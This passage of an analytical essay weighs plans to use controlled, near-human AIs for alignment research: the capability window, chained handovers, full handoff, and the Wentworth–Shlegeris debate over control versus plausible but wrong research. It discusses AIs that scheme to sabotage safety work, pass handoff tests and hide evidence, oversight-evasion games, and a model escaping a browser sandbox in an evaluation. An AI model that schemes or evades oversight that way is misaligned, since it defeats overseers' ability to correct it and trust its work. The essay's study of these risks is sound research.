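Usefulness also comes in degrees. Carlsmith points out that AIs already help grade other models' outputs during training and monitor their reasoning for signs of cheating. But people who deny that there is a window can accept this, because they are talking about *radical* improvement, and the little help that much weaker AIs can give may not be enough.

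Much of this disagreement is probably about how much help humanity needs. If it needs an original solution to aligning superintelligence, the window's lower edge is very high, and an AI that reaches it may well be able to take over. If more secure software, better forecasts and a verifiable agreement to slow down would be enough for now, the lower edge is much lower. Two people could therefore agree about what every AI can do and still disagree about whether the window exists.

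Carlsmith says it isn't clear that we will get to benefit from a sweet spot, but he thinks giving up on AI labour now would be extremely foolish, especially before anyone has made a serious effort to use it for alignment research. This is a strong argument for using the weaker AIs that already exist, but a less convincing one for building much stronger AIs to find out whether a window exists. If the no-window view is right, the first AI capable enough to test it is also capable enough to win. Even if a window exists, it might close too quickly to be useful, or people might be unable to get the AIs inside it to do their best work.

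### Safety-relevant abilities may arrive late

Carlsmith also worries that AIs will learn to automate research on making AI more capable long before they can do useful safety work. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale of capability, AIs can automate capabilities research at 50, become really useful for safety at 70, and can disempower humanity at 90. The window then runs from 70 to 90. But AIs will have been speeding up capabilities research since they reached 50, so by the time they can help with safety, developers may be moving quickly towards 90.

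One reason to expect this order is that it is fairly easy to measure whether an AI has made a program faster or a model more accurate, and much harder to measure whether it has judged the safety of a future system well. OpenAI's tests of whether its models can help improve AI lean toward what is easy to measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes five of these tests. Models have to find out why a research experiment failed, speed up a calculation on an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model, and compete on machine learning problems. None of the five requires the model to judge whether a new AI would be safe. A model could do very well on all of them and still lack the conceptual judgement and foresight that Greenblatt considers necessary for handing over safety work.

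Still, safety researchers run experiments and write code too. Carlsmith expects them to benefit from the same engineering tools as everyone else, and an AI that can explain a failed experiment should help both kinds of researcher. The delay is likely to be worst in safety research whose answers are hard to check. Developers could shorten it by training AIs specifically for that work, but they would first need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

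### Uneven abilities in 2026

The AIs that OpenAI released in 2026 don't fit well on a single capability scale. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists three kinds of dangerous capability to track separately: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one rated Critical could create unprecedented ones.

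On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert assessments. In one of those assessments, Astra broke out of the protective sandbox of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

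OpenAI did not consider Astra nearly as advanced in research. The same month, Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* described models as helping human researchers with experiments, algorithms and code, with a larger role still to come. Before GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI had released no model rated High in self-improvement, let alone Critical.

The November ratings are uneven in the same way. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in self-improvement. Infobae reports how all three models did on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, the engine that runs its web programs.

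| Model | Released in 2026 | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Successful attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Below High | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical | Below High | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High | 53.5% |

On this test Sol is almost as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra and far better than GPT-6 Astra, but it falls short of High in self-improvement. We could not see this from a single overall score for each model.

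For a limited plan, we need at least two numbers to describe an AI's capability. Let r be how useful the AI is for safety research and h how good it is at hacking. The AI is suitable for the plan only if r is at least L and h is at most U(D), where L and U(D) are now limits on two different abilities. AIs that meet both conditions may be possible, but developers won't build any of them if h passes U(D) before r reaches L.

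When more abilities matter, it is also harder to widen the window by restricting the AI. When OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2, it conceded that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. These restrictions were aimed mainly at human misuse, but a plan for containing misaligned AI could involve the same trade-off. If a countermeasure makes the AI safer by preventing it from doing much of the research, people need a more capable AI to get the same help, so the lower edge of the window rises along with the upper one.

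The Critical rating does not put Astra above Carlsmith's upper edge. Disempowering humanity would take far more than breaking into computers, probably including abilities that the three ratings don't directly measure. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI handled persuasion separately and listed autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as areas where it was still developing evaluations. The ratings don't locate the lower edge either, because an AI that can speed up AI research may not be able to do the safety work a plan needs.

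Astra can find flaws that human experts have missed while it still needs their help with research, so "roughly human-level" describes it no better than it described GPT-4. In Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that as AI surpasses humans "on more and more axes", it becomes harder to understand exactly how capable it is. A limited plan would do better to list the AI abilities it needs, the abilities it could not contain, and the defences it relies on.

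## What must be achieved before the window closes

Suppose a laboratory gets two years of safe, useful work out of AIs that cannot overpower humanity. By the end, it or a rival may be able to build an AI that can. The exit claim is that by then the laboratory will have something that makes the next stage survivable. Some proponents expect the AIs to have worked out how to align their successors. Others want to hand safety work to AIs good enough to replace human researchers, or hope the period will yield evidence, defences or agreements that delay stronger AI.

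A laboratory can keep its AIs safe and still have no way out of what *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls "the period of humans managing everything". That document, which summarises a plan for a responsible AI company, treats the way out separately from the technical work of aligning AIs and getting good safety research out of them.

### AIs that align their successors

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls the goal an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from Leike. A minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that does its job. An alignment MVP is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

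Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is a better target than aligning a superintelligence directly. If humans could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, since that is no harder. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP, which could then help them align a superintelligence. This is an argument about what is possible, though, and he worries that developers with an alignment MVP might still run out of time or give it too little computing power.

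*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of bootstrapping that starts with Agent 0, which must not be scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning a somewhat more capable Agent 1 and estimating the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 joins the work on Agent 2, and people do a smaller share of the research each time.

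Each round therefore has to produce a safe successor and a reliable estimate of how safe it is. The estimate must be calibrated, so that successors rated 99% safe are safe about 99% of the time. It must also cover whether people will be able to judge the successor's own research well enough to approve the generation after it. Failing to align the next agent is much worse if researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded, because if they know they have failed, they can at least decline to use it.

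How easily they can tell depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science, and much alignment research is empirical. For example, researchers have tested whether auditors can find an objective that somebody hid in a model. Other researchers can repeat the experiment or test predictions based on its results. They can also look inside the model and run trials at computer speed, which biologists can't do with their subjects.

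Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is his standard example, and in alignment he includes new threat models and overall safety cases. The term refers to how people can check the work, not how deep it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

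Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a great deal of empirical work would be enough to build an alignment MVP. He expects that getting from there to superintelligence will also take conceptual work, and suggests using automated empirical researchers to find better ways of evaluating that work. They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reproduce them. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

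These experiments show how well a method works when somebody knows the answer, but developers would then have to rely on it when nobody does. In conceptual work, people can examine an omission that an AI finds in a safety case and judge it for themselves, but they have nothing specific to examine when the AI says that nothing is missing.

Bowkis and colleagues think hard judgements are needed early, because even the first safety estimates have to combine many experiments that share assumptions. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, but doubts that it needs much new conceptual work that only AIs could supply. If it does need such work, the plan may be circular, because developers would need the AIs' help to establish that they could trust that help. Alignment may also improve more slowly than capability because, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate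 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points out, automated researchers have nothing to improve against where there is no benchmark.

Nobody can safely give a new agent the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so evidence that this exit has worked will be indirect. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems and testing it on harder ones to predict how it will do on problems too hard for people to check. Developers could be more confident if these predictions kept proving correct from one generation of AI to the next. But a scheming AI could behave well on every problem that people can check, so developers would need separate evidence that it wasn't scheming.

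### A chain of five handovers

Suppose developers need five successful handovers to get from Agent 0 to an aligned superintelligence. If each handover independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% isn't all catastrophe, since developers might notice a failure and stop. At 95% each, the overall chance is about 77%. For a 90% chance overall, each handover would need about a 98% chance of success.

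Developers might hope to improve these odds by taking smaller steps. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having language models play games in which one model tries to get past another's oversight. They also modelled a chain in which each successfully overseen model becomes the next overseer, and multiplied the chances of success at each step. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% of the available points on average.

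Researchers estimated that, for a 400-point gap in general ability, even a chain with the best number of steps would succeed only 9.4% of the time in a war game about an AI trying to escape, and 10.0% of the time in a game about hidden flaws in code. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. These are simple games with models that the researchers told to misbehave, so the figures are weak evidence of the odds for a real chain.

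The formula is more useful for seeing when smaller steps help. Each smaller step is safer, but there are more of them to get through. Suppose overseeing is easier than evading, giving an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Closing the 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two, and 52% in four. Without that advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two only 6%.

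The handovers probably won't be independent either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI researchers may share weights, data and training methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. A developer who treats them as independent will badly overestimate the chance that a handover is safe.

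A blind spot can also pass down the chain. Agent 1 might approve an Agent 2 with the same fault, and Agent 2 would then be no better at noticing it. The fault also matters more as the models become more capable. If the chance of success fell as a result from 90% at the first handover to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% at the next four, the whole chain would succeed only 32% of the time.

But dependence between handovers can also raise the chain's chance of success. If one fact about the training method decides all five handovers, they succeed or fail together, and the chain has a 90% chance of success instead of 59%. Later agents might also repair earlier mistakes. If they had a 50% chance of repairing each failure before it did harm, the effective success rate would rise from 90% to 95% for each handover, and from 59% to 77% for the chain.

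In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small push it rolls back to the middle, but a hard enough push sends it over the edge. He suggests that a varied population of AIs, perhaps different simulations of Yudkowsky, would break in slightly different ways and could notice and fix each other's faults. He doesn't know whether this would work, but the idea addresses the problem of identical reviewers.

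Some mistakes are much more likely to be repaired than others. An AI that wants to help but reasons badly about safety might welcome a correction, while a scheming AI would have reason to hide the fault and pass it on. Bowkis and colleagues add that science usually corrects its errors over time, but a mistaken safety estimate could lead developers to release a misaligned AI before anyone notices. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could "compound or attenuate errors", and nobody has the data to tell which effect would be larger.

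### Replacing the human researchers

With an alignment MVP, people can still review the research and step in when they find a problem, but under full handoff, safety no longer depends on their review. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets a fairly modest goal for full handoff. Magma, its imaginary AI company, only has to build an autonomous AI researcher that would finish the work of making superhuman AI safe as well as people could have.

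In his essay on passing the buck, Clymer compares handing over with continued human oversight, which has its own risks. Human overseers can leak secrets, make mistakes or approve work they no longer understand. He argues that handing over is safer under two conditions:

1. The AIs are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the task.
2. They are more trustworthy than those people, which requires them to be about as safe as they appear in tests and to stay that way until the task is finished.

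Clymer expects capability to be easier to check. Experts can question the AIs, work alongside them for months and give them long projects with known answers. For example, developers could leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of a model's training data, then see whether the model rediscovers it.

The AIs' trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an AI might complete every six-month project faithfully and defect only when asked to build its successor. Clymer thinks developers might be able to detect that intention, and expects this to be easier than predicting how an AI will behave on tasks very different from those it has been tested on.

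How capable these AIs need to be depends on their task. They could do the whole job of making superintelligence safe, or just build a more capable successor that takes over from them. In the second case, the handoff starts another chain, and the calculation above applies again, with less human checking at each step.

Clymer's conditions could justify a handoff without establishing the exit claim. Suppose people had a 20% chance of solving the remaining problems and the AIs had a 30% chance. Handing over would be the better choice, but the plan would still probably fail. Someone who claims that handoff is *enough* also has to show that the AIs have a good chance of solving those problems in the time available.

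Greenblatt's preferred exit is meant to provide that time. He would use control to get research first from AIs that greatly speed up research and development, and then from AIs as smart as top human experts. Once the laboratory had ruled out serious misalignment, it could relax control. Finally, it would have good enough reason to trust the AIs' judgement even on important questions whose answers nobody could check.

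These AIs might recommend delaying longer, building a different kind of AI, or emulating human minds on computers, rather than trying to align a superintelligence. This exit therefore requires AIs that can choose a solution well, but it doesn't require humans to know the solution in advance.

Greenblatt has said he would want these AIs to have more than three years before anyone needed to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive. In Redwood Research's later account of deference, he guesses that much less time might be enough. He thinks that, given a good start, the AIs might have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. But getting a good start is a large part of the problem, and if developers had only a 50% chance of it, the overall chance would be closer to 45%.

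Greenblatt compares the extra work of keeping each new generation trustworthy to a tax on the work of making it more capable. If a capability improvement takes two months and the tax is 50%, the AIs need another month of similar effort before they can safely move on. A rival that skips the safety work could use that month to catch up. The tax might be negligible or well over 100%, and Greenblatt hopes the AIs could get more time if they needed it.

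The time available at the start depends a lot on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a ten-year period for safety work under strong international cooperation, or one to three years if the US government secures the time. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, and its handoff might be "janky".

Developers would also have to decide when the AIs were ready without knowing exactly what is required. Greenblatt would first rule out scheming and other problems that could make tests misleading. He would then test the AIs' judgement on difficult questions whose answers people can check, and improve that judgement without merely teaching the AIs to pass the tests. Good results would support a handoff, but developers would still have to assume that the AIs' judgement is equally good on questions that nobody can check.

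### Evidence, defences and agreements

Nobody has to align a superintelligence before the window closes if people can agree not to build one yet. Carlsmith points out that automated research can help people reach that agreement even if developers never build an alignment MVP, because it could produce evidence of danger. Such evidence may be easier to obtain than evidence of safety. One convincing experiment in which a model schemes could show that a training method is dangerous, while a case for safety has to cover every serious way the model might fail.

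However, evidence will lead to a delay only if it persuades companies and governments and they reach an agreement they can enforce. Greenblatt suggests using AI labour to make this easier, for example by improving satellite tracking of data centres and methods for verifying a deal. Laboratories would also need better security, since an agreement among them would not stop someone who had stolen their most advanced model.

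80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one such agreement. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, the United States and China would prohibit rapid jumps in capability driven by automated AI research, so superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Both countries would also require frontier training data centres to publish what they do, including how they train and align their models.

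We could judge the delay by whether inspectors can account for the large training runs and whether capability advances no faster than agreed. But the delay also has to last until somebody is ready for stronger AI, or permanently if people decide never to build it. If developers reached 2040 without knowing how to align a superintelligence, they would still need a way out of the delay, which is why critics complain that limited plans only postpone the hard problem. It is also uncertain whether anyone would stop in time.

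Carlsmith suggests that people could use a long pause for ordinary human research or for the kind of human enhancement that Soares and Yudkowsky wanted. Emulated human brains are attractive partly because they might have human values from the start. Carlsmith worries about how hard a long global pause would be to achieve and thinks it unwise to count on one. But he considers extra time extremely valuable even if automated research goes well.

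These exits can fail for the same reason. If the AIs are secretly scheming, they could sabotage the alignment research, pass the tests for handoff and hide the evidence that would have persuaded governments to wait. That possibility weakens an otherwise reasonable defense of a limited plan, which is that at least one exit will probably work.

### What stories about superhuman models can test

Even if a story about a superhuman model doesn't refute the in-window claim, it can describe the problem that the laboratory has to solve before it leaves the window. The SmartVault's human simulator, which reports whatever a person would believe, did no harm while a weak AI ran the vault. But if the laboratory plans to use the same reporter to oversee a superintelligence, the story is a direct objection to its exit claim.

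For such an objection to work, the critic has to explain what the near-human AIs produced, why the developers relied on it, and how the stronger model gets past it. Positing a very clever AI isn't enough. Nor is showing that humans couldn't have aligned that model by themselves, since the plan is to have far more labour available than humans alone could provide. Wentworth's story, in which the researcher's test fails to expose the early AI's mistake, has the right form.

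Defenders might say that the AIs would have found the mistake through their research. Defenders can hardly describe that research in detail, because if they already knew how to align a superintelligence, they wouldn't need the AIs to work it out. But they can fairly offer evidence that the AIs and their reviewers find similar mistakes elsewhere. If they have none, the critic has good reason not to accept the exit claim.

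In a handoff, the AIs take on the problem in the story. Developers need reason to think the AIs will recognise it and refuse to build the dangerous model until they have solved it, but developers don't need to have solved it themselves. They could test this by having the AIs play both sides of ARC's builder-breaker game. If the AIs kept missing failures that human researchers could find, they would not be ready to replace those researchers.

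The same failure story can support a plan to delay building superintelligence. If a critic convincingly shows that no known method would work on a superintelligence, governments have more reason to agree not to build one. The story counts against this plan only if somebody builds one anyway, perhaps in secret, or if the delay ends before anyone has a better method.

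## The charge that the hard problem is only postponed

Some critics accept that a limited plan could work on early systems. They object that it would leave the hardest part of alignment, making a superintelligence safe, unsolved, and that the effort behind the plan has gone into the easier part.

### Research that looks right and is wrong

*The Case Against AI Control Research* puts this complaint to control researchers. Wentworth divides the future into two phases, with early transformative AI in the first and superintelligence in the second. His argument runs roughly like this:

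1. Superintelligence will probably kill or disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems.
2. Most of the risk therefore lies in the second phase, and early AI matters mainly because it might help solve those problems.
3. The likeliest way for this to go wrong is that early AI produces research that looks right and is wrong, without intending to deceive anyone.
4. Control researchers work only on intentional deception by early AI.
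5. So control research does little about most of the risk.

Wentworth calls the bad research "slop". In the story he considers most typical, a laboratory's alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence, and the answer seems fine at first glance. The team misses the flaw in it because they have only worked on near-term models, and nobody can test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The laboratory adopts the answer, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the flaw too late or never.

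He adds seven variants. In three, the organisation is at fault because its leaders never ask for the research, its leaders want the research only for show, or the company implements a simplified version of a good solution. In another, the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, somebody correctly concludes that the AI isn't scheming, but the AI's research is still wrong.

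One commenter objected that no technical research could fix the three leadership failures, and that the other four would defeat every kind of safety research, so it was odd to count them against control. Wentworth replied that technical understanding does help organisations. People understand electrical engineering well enough for companies to coordinate around it, regulators to base rules on it, and average engineers to work in it without fooling themselves. He conceded that some other areas of safety research have the same problems as control. So his stories are a good reason to want a deeper understanding of AI, but they don't show that control is a worse use of researchers' time than most alternatives.

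Wentworth expects that an AI could make discoveries in physics and still produce slop about alignment. Developers train AI on what evaluators approve of, and evaluators have predictable biases when they can't check an answer properly. An answer that appeals to those biases can score higher than a correct one. Bowkis and colleagues share this worry, and identify tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed" as a central difficulty for automated alignment.

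Another commenter thought that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would know when it was writing slop. Wentworth replied with the example of a model trained only to predict text. It might write excellent research with one prompt and mediocre research with another, because in the second case it is predicting what mediocre researchers would write and needn't consider what a better one would say. Even an AI that knew about all these failures would need some reason to avoid them, and Wentworth doesn't think training would supply one.

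*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* discusses training AIs on tasks that people can grade, in the hope that they will keep aiming at the truth on tasks that people can't. One worry is that the AIs might be like university students who can finish a one-month project but couldn't spend ten years on a Nobel-worthy discovery. That would be disappointing but less dangerous than slop, because unfinished work is easier to notice than a convincing wrong answer.

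Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early AI will carry over. Suppose developers reach superintelligence by letting a model reason at enormous length, until its written reasoning resembles the records of a whole society. No person could read it all, and even summarising it accurately would be a hard research problem. The reasoning might also have little to do with what the system does, just as a charity can discuss poverty constantly without reducing it. People who had learned to judge a model by reading a few pages of its reasoning would have to find another method.

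### What Shlegeris would still spend on sabotage

Shlegeris thought Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but he wasn't convinced that control should therefore get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. If early AIs scheme, they could escape or do massive damage to the research, and preventing this seems valuable on almost any view of what comes later. He felt the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to ignore the problem. He had not estimated its importance in detail, partly because he would have to forecast things like whether escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligences they couldn't control.

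He also said that control covers getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming, although researchers had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He treats getting useful research out of AIs that *aren't* scheming as a separate problem that needs somewhat different techniques. This is the problem Wentworth calls slop. On that point, the two largely agree about what control researchers do but disagree about how much it matters.

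Shlegeris calls control a research direction, not a complete plan. In its original case for control, Redwood also asked laboratories to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI could solve the critical problems. One commenter wanted advocates of control to say more clearly that they need a pause, because without one, people would use the same AI labour to build superintelligence faster. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, but that this doesn't make it wrong. He still thinks it's a good bet to help developers get more use out of AI for a given amount of risk.

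About eight months after the essay, Wentworth described the disagreement he and Shlegeris had left unresolved. He expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth thought that Shlegeris had not argued against the core of his critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's main belief.

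They did make a start elsewhere in the thread. Wentworth wrote that if slop and scheming both stayed at roughly their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using AI for alignment. He was judging by the models of early 2025, so developers would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation. He also suggested reasons why scheming might never be the main obstacle. For example, reading a model's reasoning might keep working well enough, or the AIs might fail to cooperate with each other. Shlegeris replied that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs are also scheming. Both could be right, since Wentworth was mostly discussing how likely scheming is and Shlegeris how much worse it would make things.

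### Plans that go around the problem

In his 2022 survey of alignment proposals, Soares supposes that a research project achieves everything its authors hope for, and asks whether the central difficulty would still be there. We can set out his complaint as follows:

1. The central difficulty is keeping a powerful AI directed at any chosen goal once its capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training (his sharp left turn).
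2. Most alignment researchers would leave this difficulty untouched even if their projects succeeded.
3. Nobody is likely to overcome it in time unless many more people try.
4. So humanity's prospects are poor, even if much of the current research succeeds.

One of Soares's examples is a proposal, which he associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, because it involves what the listener believes and what counts as misleading them. If nobody knows how to keep a powerful AI working towards making diamond, then nobody knows how to keep it truthful either.

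Soares does support interpretability research, which tries to read what is going on inside a model, though he thinks the people doing it are aiming too low. He also praises Wentworth's research on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. He doubts it will work, but thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it did. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent ideas of that kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even though he doubted each one.

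He thinks it is good that some people are looking for ways around the central difficulty, but he worries that nearly everyone is doing so, leaving the field with "contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A". He describes the problem as only normally hard, and expects humanity to die because too few people work on it directly.

This is an objection to how researchers divide their effort. Someone could fully agree with it and still want laboratories to control their early AIs well. The objection is right that even perfect control would not align a superintelligence, but control's advocates don't dispute that.

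Greenblatt offers a reason to doubt the third premise, at least if it means that many more *humans* have to try. A commenter on Wentworth's essay thought control could succeed only if untrusted AIs came up with entirely new research agendas, and saw no sign that humans alone would learn to align very superintelligent AI within ten years. Greenblatt replied that he is aiming for handoff to AIs that are not superintelligent. He doubts that anyone needs new research agendas to make it substantially likelier that these AIs would be well aligned, competent at open-ended work, and wise.

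The other commenter partly conceded, saying that aiming for trustworthy, slightly superhuman AIs made things "much better", but still saw a lot of open research between today's methods and trusting AIs enough to stop monitoring them. A third participant agreed with Greenblatt that building successors at least as trustworthy as humans is notably easier than solving superintelligence alignment directly.

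Greenblatt's AIs would still have to overcome Soares's difficulty or persuade people not to build the systems that raise it. But far more researchers might then be working on it, which answers the complaint that hardly anyone is. More researchers wouldn't resolve another of Soares's doubts, though. When discussing tools for reading an AI's concepts, he suggests that the ability to understand such an alien mind might first appear in systems that have already gone through the sudden jump. If the same is true of the ability to align one, Greenblatt's AIs would be either too weak for the job or already dangerous.

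### The ordering error

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium* (2024), make a more basic objection to using AI to align AI. They say the strategy gets things in the wrong order:

1. Developers can safely rely on an AI's alignment research only if they can trust the AI or check the research.
2. They can't trust the AI until they have aligned it.
3. They can't check the research fast enough, because the AI would produce far more than people could understand.
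4. So they have to achieve alignment before AI can help them achieve it.

They compare human reviewers to preschoolers checking the work of a million Einsteins. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they complain that alignment gets "implicitly solved" somewhere in the story, although nobody proposes a plan for solving it.

The argument is circular only if "alignment" means the same thing in both halves of the conclusion, and in Leike's version of bootstrapping it doesn't. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he asks only that the first system make more progress on alignment than people can. Similarly, toolmakers once used crude lathes to make the parts for more accurate ones.

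Under Leike's reply, developers still have to align the first system. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to do this for early human-level systems without solving alignment in general. Developers would use many safeguards to catch misalignment in a model and correct it. This might be enough for the first system, but only if the safeguards can catch the kind of misalignment it has.

Some alignment may also happen before developers deliberately attempt it. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models trained on human writing now "understand human values fairly innately". That removes an old worry that nobody would know how to explain human values to a machine. But a scheming AI could understand those values too, so this understanding doesn't show that an AI can be trusted with alignment research.

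Control avoids the second premise but relies more on the third, because people who don't trust the AI have to check its research. As Carlsmith argues, checking is easier for experiments than for conceptual questions.

Leahy and colleagues therefore seem wrong to think that the order must be a mistake, but right to ask who aligns the first system, and how. Some people who want AI's help agree that this work can't wait. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) denies that current alignment is good enough to hand the work over to automated researchers. It predicts that AI will help with repeated rounds of experiments but won't be a "magic bullet", and argues that waiting for AI to solve alignment is too risky.

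Carlsmith shifts the burden of proof to the critics. He describes one feedback loop in which AIs help build more capable AIs and another in which they help make AI development safer. If developers use AI labour only in the first loop, safety researchers will quickly fall behind. For example, if AI made capabilities research ten times faster while people did safety research at the old speed, safety researchers who had ten years to prepare for a dangerous capability would have only one. To avoid this without AI's help, people would have to slow capabilities research a great deal, for a long time.

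He therefore wants a strong argument from anyone who would rely solely on restraint, human research, or both. Leahy and colleagues offer part of one. They think that coexisting with very powerful AI would take Nobel-worthy breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't enough time. They propose global governance strong enough to stop the race, but admit that the world is far from achieving it. Someone who shares their pessimism about alignment might therefore still think that governance is even less likely to succeed.

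Carlsmith's argument has limits too, since AI labour could be the best option and still not be good enough. He also wants restraint, and lists several ways the hope of using AI for safety could backfire. It could give companies cover for dangerous development, make people complacent about the work left to humans, or distract them from holding AI back. Any of these would make the postponed problem harder to solve.

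### What the early phase is worth

Wentworth's two phases let us put numbers on the dispute, as one of his commenters did. The commenter assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe in phase one and a 99% risk in phase two. Humanity has to survive both phases, so its overall chance is

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.009, or 0.9%.

The commenter then supposed that an extra billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever phase it went to. Spending it on control would cut the phase-one risk from 10% to 5%, while spending it on alignment would cut the phase-two risk only from 99% to 98%. The numbers are invented but consistent with Wentworth's views, since he had called 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully.

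Someone less pessimistic about superintelligence might put the phase-two risk at 50%. Doubling the odds of survival from 1:1 to 2:1 would then lower that risk to about 33%.

| Where the extra billion goes | Overall survival if phase-two risk starts at 99% | Overall survival if phase-two risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 45% |
| Control (phase one) | 0.95% | 47.5% |
| Alignment (phase two) | 1.8% | 60% |

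The commenter took this as a reply to Wentworth, arguing that a billion dollars is cheap for even an extra 0.05 percentage points on humanity's chance of survival, so people should fund both control and alignment. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless. But if there is only one billion to spend, spending it on alignment improves the chance of survival 18 times as much as spending it on control in the first case, and six times as much in the second, which is closer to what Wentworth was claiming.

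These figures support his case even more strongly than that. If control removed the phase-one risk entirely, overall survival would rise only to 1% in the first case and 50% in the second, less than the first billion spent on alignment would achieve. When the same money doubles the odds of survival in either phase, it does more good in the riskier one. Someone who put the phase-two risk at 5% would therefore prefer to spend the money on control, which would raise overall survival from 85.5% to about 90%, compared with about 88% for alignment.

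The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the money goes equally far in each phase. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a billion dollars might achieve very little. If it raised phase-two survival from 1% to only 1.05%, control would be a slightly better use of the money. Soares would reply that the problem looks intractable partly because so few people have tried to solve it.

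The calculation also treats the phases as separate, although the main reason to want safe early AI is that it could help with what comes next. We can work out how much it would have to help. With the phase-one risk at 5%, matching the 1.8% that alignment spending achieves requires a phase-two survival of

0.018 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9%.

So the billion spent on control would by itself have to nearly double the chance of surviving phase two, from 1% to 1.9%. In the less pessimistic case, it would have to raise that chance from 50% to about 63%.

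Control could have such an effect by preventing sabotage. Suppose early AI would otherwise secretly ruin the safety research in a fraction *s* of cases, and humanity survives phase two only if the research is sound. Preventing all of this sabotage would multiply phase-two survival by 1/(1 − *s*). To reach the break-even points, *s* would have to be at least 47% in the first case and 21% in the second. Control can't do enough this way if Wentworth is right that early AI will rarely scheme successfully, but perhaps it can if Shlegeris is right that scheming is a major threat. The calculation therefore depends largely on a question they never debated.

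Early safety could affect phase two in other ways. Alex Mallen suggested in the thread that control would help somewhat by letting people gather more evidence of the danger of racing to superintelligence. Another commenter worried that if control prevents minor disasters, people may never become alarmed enough to stop before they build something that control can't handle. Shlegeris replied that this would count against alignment research too, and that control might also let people catch an AI in the act, which would alarm them without a disaster. If control lowered phase-two survival even slightly, it could do more harm than good. In the first case, a fall from 1% to below about 0.95% would be enough.

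### Incomplete plans and refuted plans

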